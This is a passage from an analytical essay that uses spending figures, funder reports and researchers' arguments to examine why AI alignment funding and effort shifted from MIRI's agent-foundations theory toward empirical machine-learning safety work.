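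A more plausible version is that the newcomers had never expected a fast takeoff. In 2016 the median machine learning researcher saw only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of outperforming human workers at every task. By joining the field, people with that view could have changed the balance without anyone changing their mind. But they also had years of machine learning training, which would explain their choice of research whatever they thought about takeoff.

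The timing test is much weaker for the years after 2017. For each dollar MIRI spent, everyone else combined spent about $1.50 on technical safety in 2016 and about $13 in 2022. Most of the growth relative to MIRI therefore came after the arguments for slow takeoff were public, even though MIRI's share fell by more percentage points before then.

MIRI's finances don't suggest that the arguments in the 2018 articles led most of its donors to stop funding theory. Its spending doubled between 2018 and 2020, Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI in February 2020, and MIRI's income reached a record $25.6 million in 2021.

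### Shrinkage or growth elsewhere

A share can fall because theory shrinks or because other work grows. If $T$ is spending on theory and $O$ is other technical spending, theory's share is

$$\frac{T}{T + O}$$

and changing one quantity at a time shows how much each contributed. The table counts all of MIRI's budget as theory and gives spending in millions of dollars.

| | 2014 | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
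| MIRI ($T$) | 0.95 | 1.84 | 5.33 |
| Other technical work ($O$) | 0 | 2.82 | 71.1 |
| Theory share | 100% | 39% | 7% |

Growth in other spending caused the whole fall in theory's share, and MIRI's growth partly offset it. If other spending had stayed at zero, the share would have stayed at 100%. If MIRI's spending had stayed at $0.95 million, the share in 2016 would have been 25%, 14 percentage points lower than it was.

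The same was true of the longer period to 2022. MIRI's spending nearly tripled between 2016 and 2022, while other technical spending grew about 25-fold. To keep 39% of the total, MIRI would have had to spend about $46 million in 2022, nearly nine times what it did. The 2022 figure for other technical spending is rough because it combines Open Philanthropy's grants with an estimate of company spending.

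MIRI's spending fell from $7.72 million in 2020 to $5.33 million in 2022, according to its filings on ProPublica. MIRI (2024) explained that it had scaled back its ambitions for alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy. If it had still spent $7.72 million in 2022, theory's share would have been 10% instead of 7%. Even that difference overstates the cut in research, because MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) attributes most of that year's overspending to moving staff and taking precautions during the pandemic.

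No comparable total for other technical spending exists for 2018 to 2021, but a very rough estimate can be made from Vox's figure of about 50 technical researchers in 2020. If ten worked at MIRI and the other 40 cost $300,000 each, theory's share of spending was 39%, slightly above Farquhar's forecast for 2017. If there were 100 researchers outside MIRI, the share was 20%. Theory may therefore have held its share for several years and then lost most of it after 2020, when organisations such as Redwood Research opened and grew quickly.

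All these calculations could miss a decline in theory inside MIRI. When it announced its machine learning agenda in 2016, MIRI assigned half its team to it. That August, MIRI (2016) named six researchers for agent foundations and related problems and five for machine learning, while Soares and Yudkowsky planned to split their time between research and explanatory writing. Counting only half the 2016 budget as theory gives $0.92 million, almost the same as in 2014, and a share of 20%. Half is an extreme assumption, because only two of MIRI's seven research fellows were working on the new agenda by December.

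The uncertainty is greater for 2020. MIRI spent less on agent foundations that year than the 2016 total of $1.84 million only if that work took less than about a quarter of its 2020 budget. This is possible, because MIRI described the projects it started in 2017 as its largest focus in recent years. If so, theory shrank, and part of the growth outside theory was at MIRI.

### What funders and MIRI wrote

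Open Philanthropy explained its doubts about agent foundations in unusual detail when it gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. MIRI had chosen five recent results for review, four on logical uncertainty and one on self-reference. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them reviewed each of the four results that had been written up as papers. Outside academics also reviewed the papers, and Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

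Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress. It reported that its advisers thought an intelligent graduate student working without supervision might have produced as much in one to three years. One paper, by Fallenstein and Kumar, did impress its outside reviewer. The advisers also doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would do much to reduce the risk from AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

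That last reason is about when AI arrives and how people build it. It doesn't depend on takeoff speed, because a deep learning system could pass human ability either suddenly or gradually. Open Philanthropy also suspected that safety research works best in close contact with the latest machine learning. That suspicion might depend on a gradual takeoff, but it could just as easily depend only on dangerous systems using current methods.

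Christiano's position is evidence against the takeoff explanation. He later became the best-known advocate of slow takeoff, yet he tended to be the most optimistic of the four advisers about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy thought this might be because he understood the alignment problem more deeply.

Open Philanthropy did not mention takeoff when it explained its much larger grant in 2017 either. It cited a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher. It had also made several other AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. It was still sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions and arguments, but it had become more confident that MIRI's unusual approach had some chance of being extremely valuable.

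Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, gave his own reasons in a 2017 assessment of "highly reliable agent design", the part of agent foundations that seeks a complete and principled account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he gave a mature version of the theory only about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI, even if they did little other alignment research.

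Dewey's estimate was low because he could find no case in which anyone had used a complete theory of this kind to fix or design a real AI system, and because few AI researchers he respected were enthusiastic about the work. He then reduced it from 20% to about 10% because he thought it was more promising to train systems that reason in ways people demonstrate or approve of, and that check with people when unsure.

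One of Dewey's supporting arguments is related to takeoff speed. He thought that if ignorance of the theory exposed researchers to unknown problems, there was a good chance that some would show up as failures in earlier, weaker systems. Researchers could then respond, but only if they had enough time before the dangerous systems arrived, and a fast takeoff might not leave that time. But Dewey also expected some failures to appear only in very capable systems, and he had previously written a paper, which MIRI recommended to its readers that year, on how to end the risk from a fast takeoff. He therefore took fast takeoff seriously and still preferred learning from people.

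Soares replied that developers who lacked a theory would have to make important design decisions by guesswork and trial and error. He compared early mistakes to a choice programmers made in the early 1970s about how the C language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security flaws. The disagreement was partly about whether people can correct such mistakes later, and takeoff speed would affect that. But neither Dewey nor Soares described it as a disagreement about takeoff.

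MIRI's explanations mostly concern how soon AI might arrive. In 2017 its senior staff decided that general AI was likely to come sooner than they had thought. They cited growing investment and AlphaGo, which in a few months went from being unable to beat the weakest professional Go players to dominating the best. MIRI therefore gave more weight to scenarios in which general AI resembles present machine learning systems. If anything, AlphaGo's rapid improvement was a reason to expect sudden jumps.

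In 2018 MIRI gave several reasons for its new, programming-heavy projects. It could now use good engineers, whereas before it had known how to speed up its research only by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician. It also had more money, and many of its staff were alarmed by how quickly machine learning was advancing. MIRI thought contact with a lively practical field would help produce ideas, but it did not plan to make existing systems more robust. It expected a general AI built on similar principles to be too opaque to align, however much robustness improved.

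Two years later MIRI reported that these projects had "largely failed". It had lost hope in them partly because progress was too slow given how soon it thought general AI might arrive. It remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals and expected its next projects to look little like the research popular elsewhere, so it had not moved to mainstream empirical work.

These documents can't rule out takeoff expectations as an unstated reason, since people often leave out assumptions they share with their readers. The documents also come from only one funder and one research institute. Companies accounted for 57% of the technical money outside MIRI in 2016, and none of these documents explains those companies' decisions.

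### Other explanations

Deep learning's success is probably the best single explanation for the growth of empirical safety research. Before the 2010s, few AI systems could do anything that resembled the behaviour theorists worried about. By 2017, researchers could train a simulated robot from human judgements and see where the training went wrong. This explanation accounts for the timing and for the advisers' main objection to MIRI, and it doesn't depend on whether people expected a fast or slow takeoff.

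Deep learning's history also gave people a reason to distrust theory. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that almost all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition, and predicts that progress in aligning such systems will come the same way. The post applies this argument even to Christiano's later mathematical work on neural networks, so it objects to theoretical methods as well as to the study of idealised agents.

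But deep learning explains less of the academic growth in 2016, because many of FLI's awards went to other kinds of AI research. A better explanation for these grants is that an open competition suited established researchers, who could propose projects that extended existing work and employ students to do them. Agent foundations had no comparable academic field, so few people were in a position to apply.

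Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from training more people who understood both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. Few AI researchers were interested in MIRI's theory, so funding it would do less to attract them. A funder could therefore prefer empirical research to build the field, even if it thought theory equally likely to solve the problem.

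Company hiring was also a major cause. Farquhar reported that several important researchers had moved from MIRI, FHI and FLI to DeepMind and OpenAI. If companies had spent nothing on safety in 2016, theory's share would have been 60% instead of 39%. Without the academic projects, including CHAI, it would have been 53%. Company spending accounts for more of the fall than the academic projects do, but neither accounts for all of it.

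John Wentworth, whose own research is mostly theoretical, proposed another mechanism in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He compared alignment researchers to a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight because he can see better there. In his example, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on an easier problem, produces something tangible, and keeps his motivation and funding.

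If theorists and experimenters leave at different rates, the balance can change even if nobody changes their view of takeoff. Suppose 100 people start in theory and 100 in experimental work, and each year half the remaining theorists leave but only a tenth of the remaining experimenters do. After three years, about 13 theorists and 73 experimenters remain, so theory's share has fallen from 50% to 15%.

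Wentworth also thought newcomers avoided hard problems almost by reflex. He blamed recruitment through effective altruism student clubs, because he thought their typical members lacked the technical background to see where to begin. He wanted the field to recruit people with roughly the knowledge of a physics postdoc.

Several readers disagreed with Wentworth. One later reviewer thought that much of the work he criticised was a sensible response to how tractable the problems were, and that he was wrong about the technical backgrounds of people in the MATS training programme. In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, another reader pointed out that agent foundations lacks reliable feedback on whether its mathematics is leading anywhere useful. Someone else recalled that critics had dismissed neural networks as superficial pattern matching before the networks turned out to be a large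 step forward. Easy problems can lead to hard ones, and Wentworth allowed that easy work might sometimes be the right work.

His account also fits the later years better than the early ones. University researchers and a few experienced company staff did most of the new work in 2015 and 2016, and student clubs can't explain their choices. By 2022 the field had many more junior researchers and programmes to train them, so selection for quick results could have had a much larger effect.

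Another commenter thought that MIRI's pessimism had damaged theory's reputation, because many people took its apparent admission of defeat to mean that every similar approach was doomed. If so, their conclusion was too broad, since the projects MIRI gave up on in 2020 were the programming-heavy ones from 2017. Also in 2020, MIRI still chose two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work that year: a new mathematical description of agents and their environments, and a theory of how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis one can consider. Loss of confidence in MIRI can't explain the fall before 2017, but it may have discouraged newcomers after 2020.

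### The case for takeoff

Expecting a slower takeoff could still have made experiments look more valuable. If AI improves gradually, the first dangerous systems should resemble the ones just before them, and researchers can check at each stage whether their methods still work.

Even a moderate change of opinion about takeoff speed could affect which kind of work an undecided researcher preferred. Suppose a researcher thinks experiments on current systems have a 60% chance of being useful if takeoff is slow and 20% if it is fast, while theory has a 40% chance either way. If the researcher puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 70%, experiments have a 32% chance of being useful, and theory looks better. If that 70% falls to 30%, experiments have a 48% chance and look better than theory.

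Deep learning had given researchers something to study, and expecting a slow takeoff could have added to its effect by giving them a reason to think the results would last. The best evidence that it did is circumstantial. Other technical work grew fastest relative to theory after the 2018 articles, and in the 2020 survey 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the Superintelligence scenario since joining the field. But the same years brought far more capable language models and large new safety teams, which would probably have drawn people into experiments anyway.

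Cause and effect could also have run the other way. Wentworth imagines a company head who wants to win the race to build general AI and asks two safety thinkers, "Eliezer" and "Paul", for advice. "Eliezer" thinks racing is incompatible with alignment. "Paul" has a view that leaves some room for racing, so the company adopts a version of his view. If real companies chose their safety ideas this way, their growth could have made gradualist views more common among researchers. A survey would then find more people expecting a slow takeoff and doing experiments, even though the expectation had not caused the work.

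### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about individuals, which totals for the whole field can't test.

| Explanation | Prediction | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Slower takeoff | People move to experiments after changing their view of takeoff, even if their view of deep learning stays the same | Dated forecasts by researchers and funders |
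| Deep learning's success | People who expect a fast takeoff from deep learning also choose experiments | Forecasts that ask about method as well as speed |
| Company hiring | People change subject when they join a company, whatever they expect | Job histories and rejected offers |
| Academic grants | Theory is rare among applications as well as awards | Funders' lists of rejected applications |
| Tractable problems | Many newcomers start in theory, but more of them leave | Records of what trainees worked on each year |

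The best test would be people who expected a fast takeoff from systems like today's. Deep learning's success gives them a reason to do experiments, but if the takeoff explanation is right, many of them will still prefer theory. MIRI is the closest documented case. Yudkowsky still expected a fast takeoff, and after 2017 MIRI thought general AI was more likely to resemble current machine learning. Yet it looked for an alternative to neural networks instead of studying them. This fits the takeoff explanation, although MIRI's stated reason was that neural networks were too opaque.

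FLI's records from 2015 could test the explanation based on academic grants more directly. Two of its 37 awards were clearly for agent foundations. If about 15 of the nearly 300 applications were also for agent foundations, the field made up roughly 5% of both, and the awards matched the supply of proposals. If 60 of the applications were, theorists applied in large numbers and FLI rejected nearly all of them. In that case, its reviewers' comments might show whether they expected a slow takeoff or just preferred other projects.
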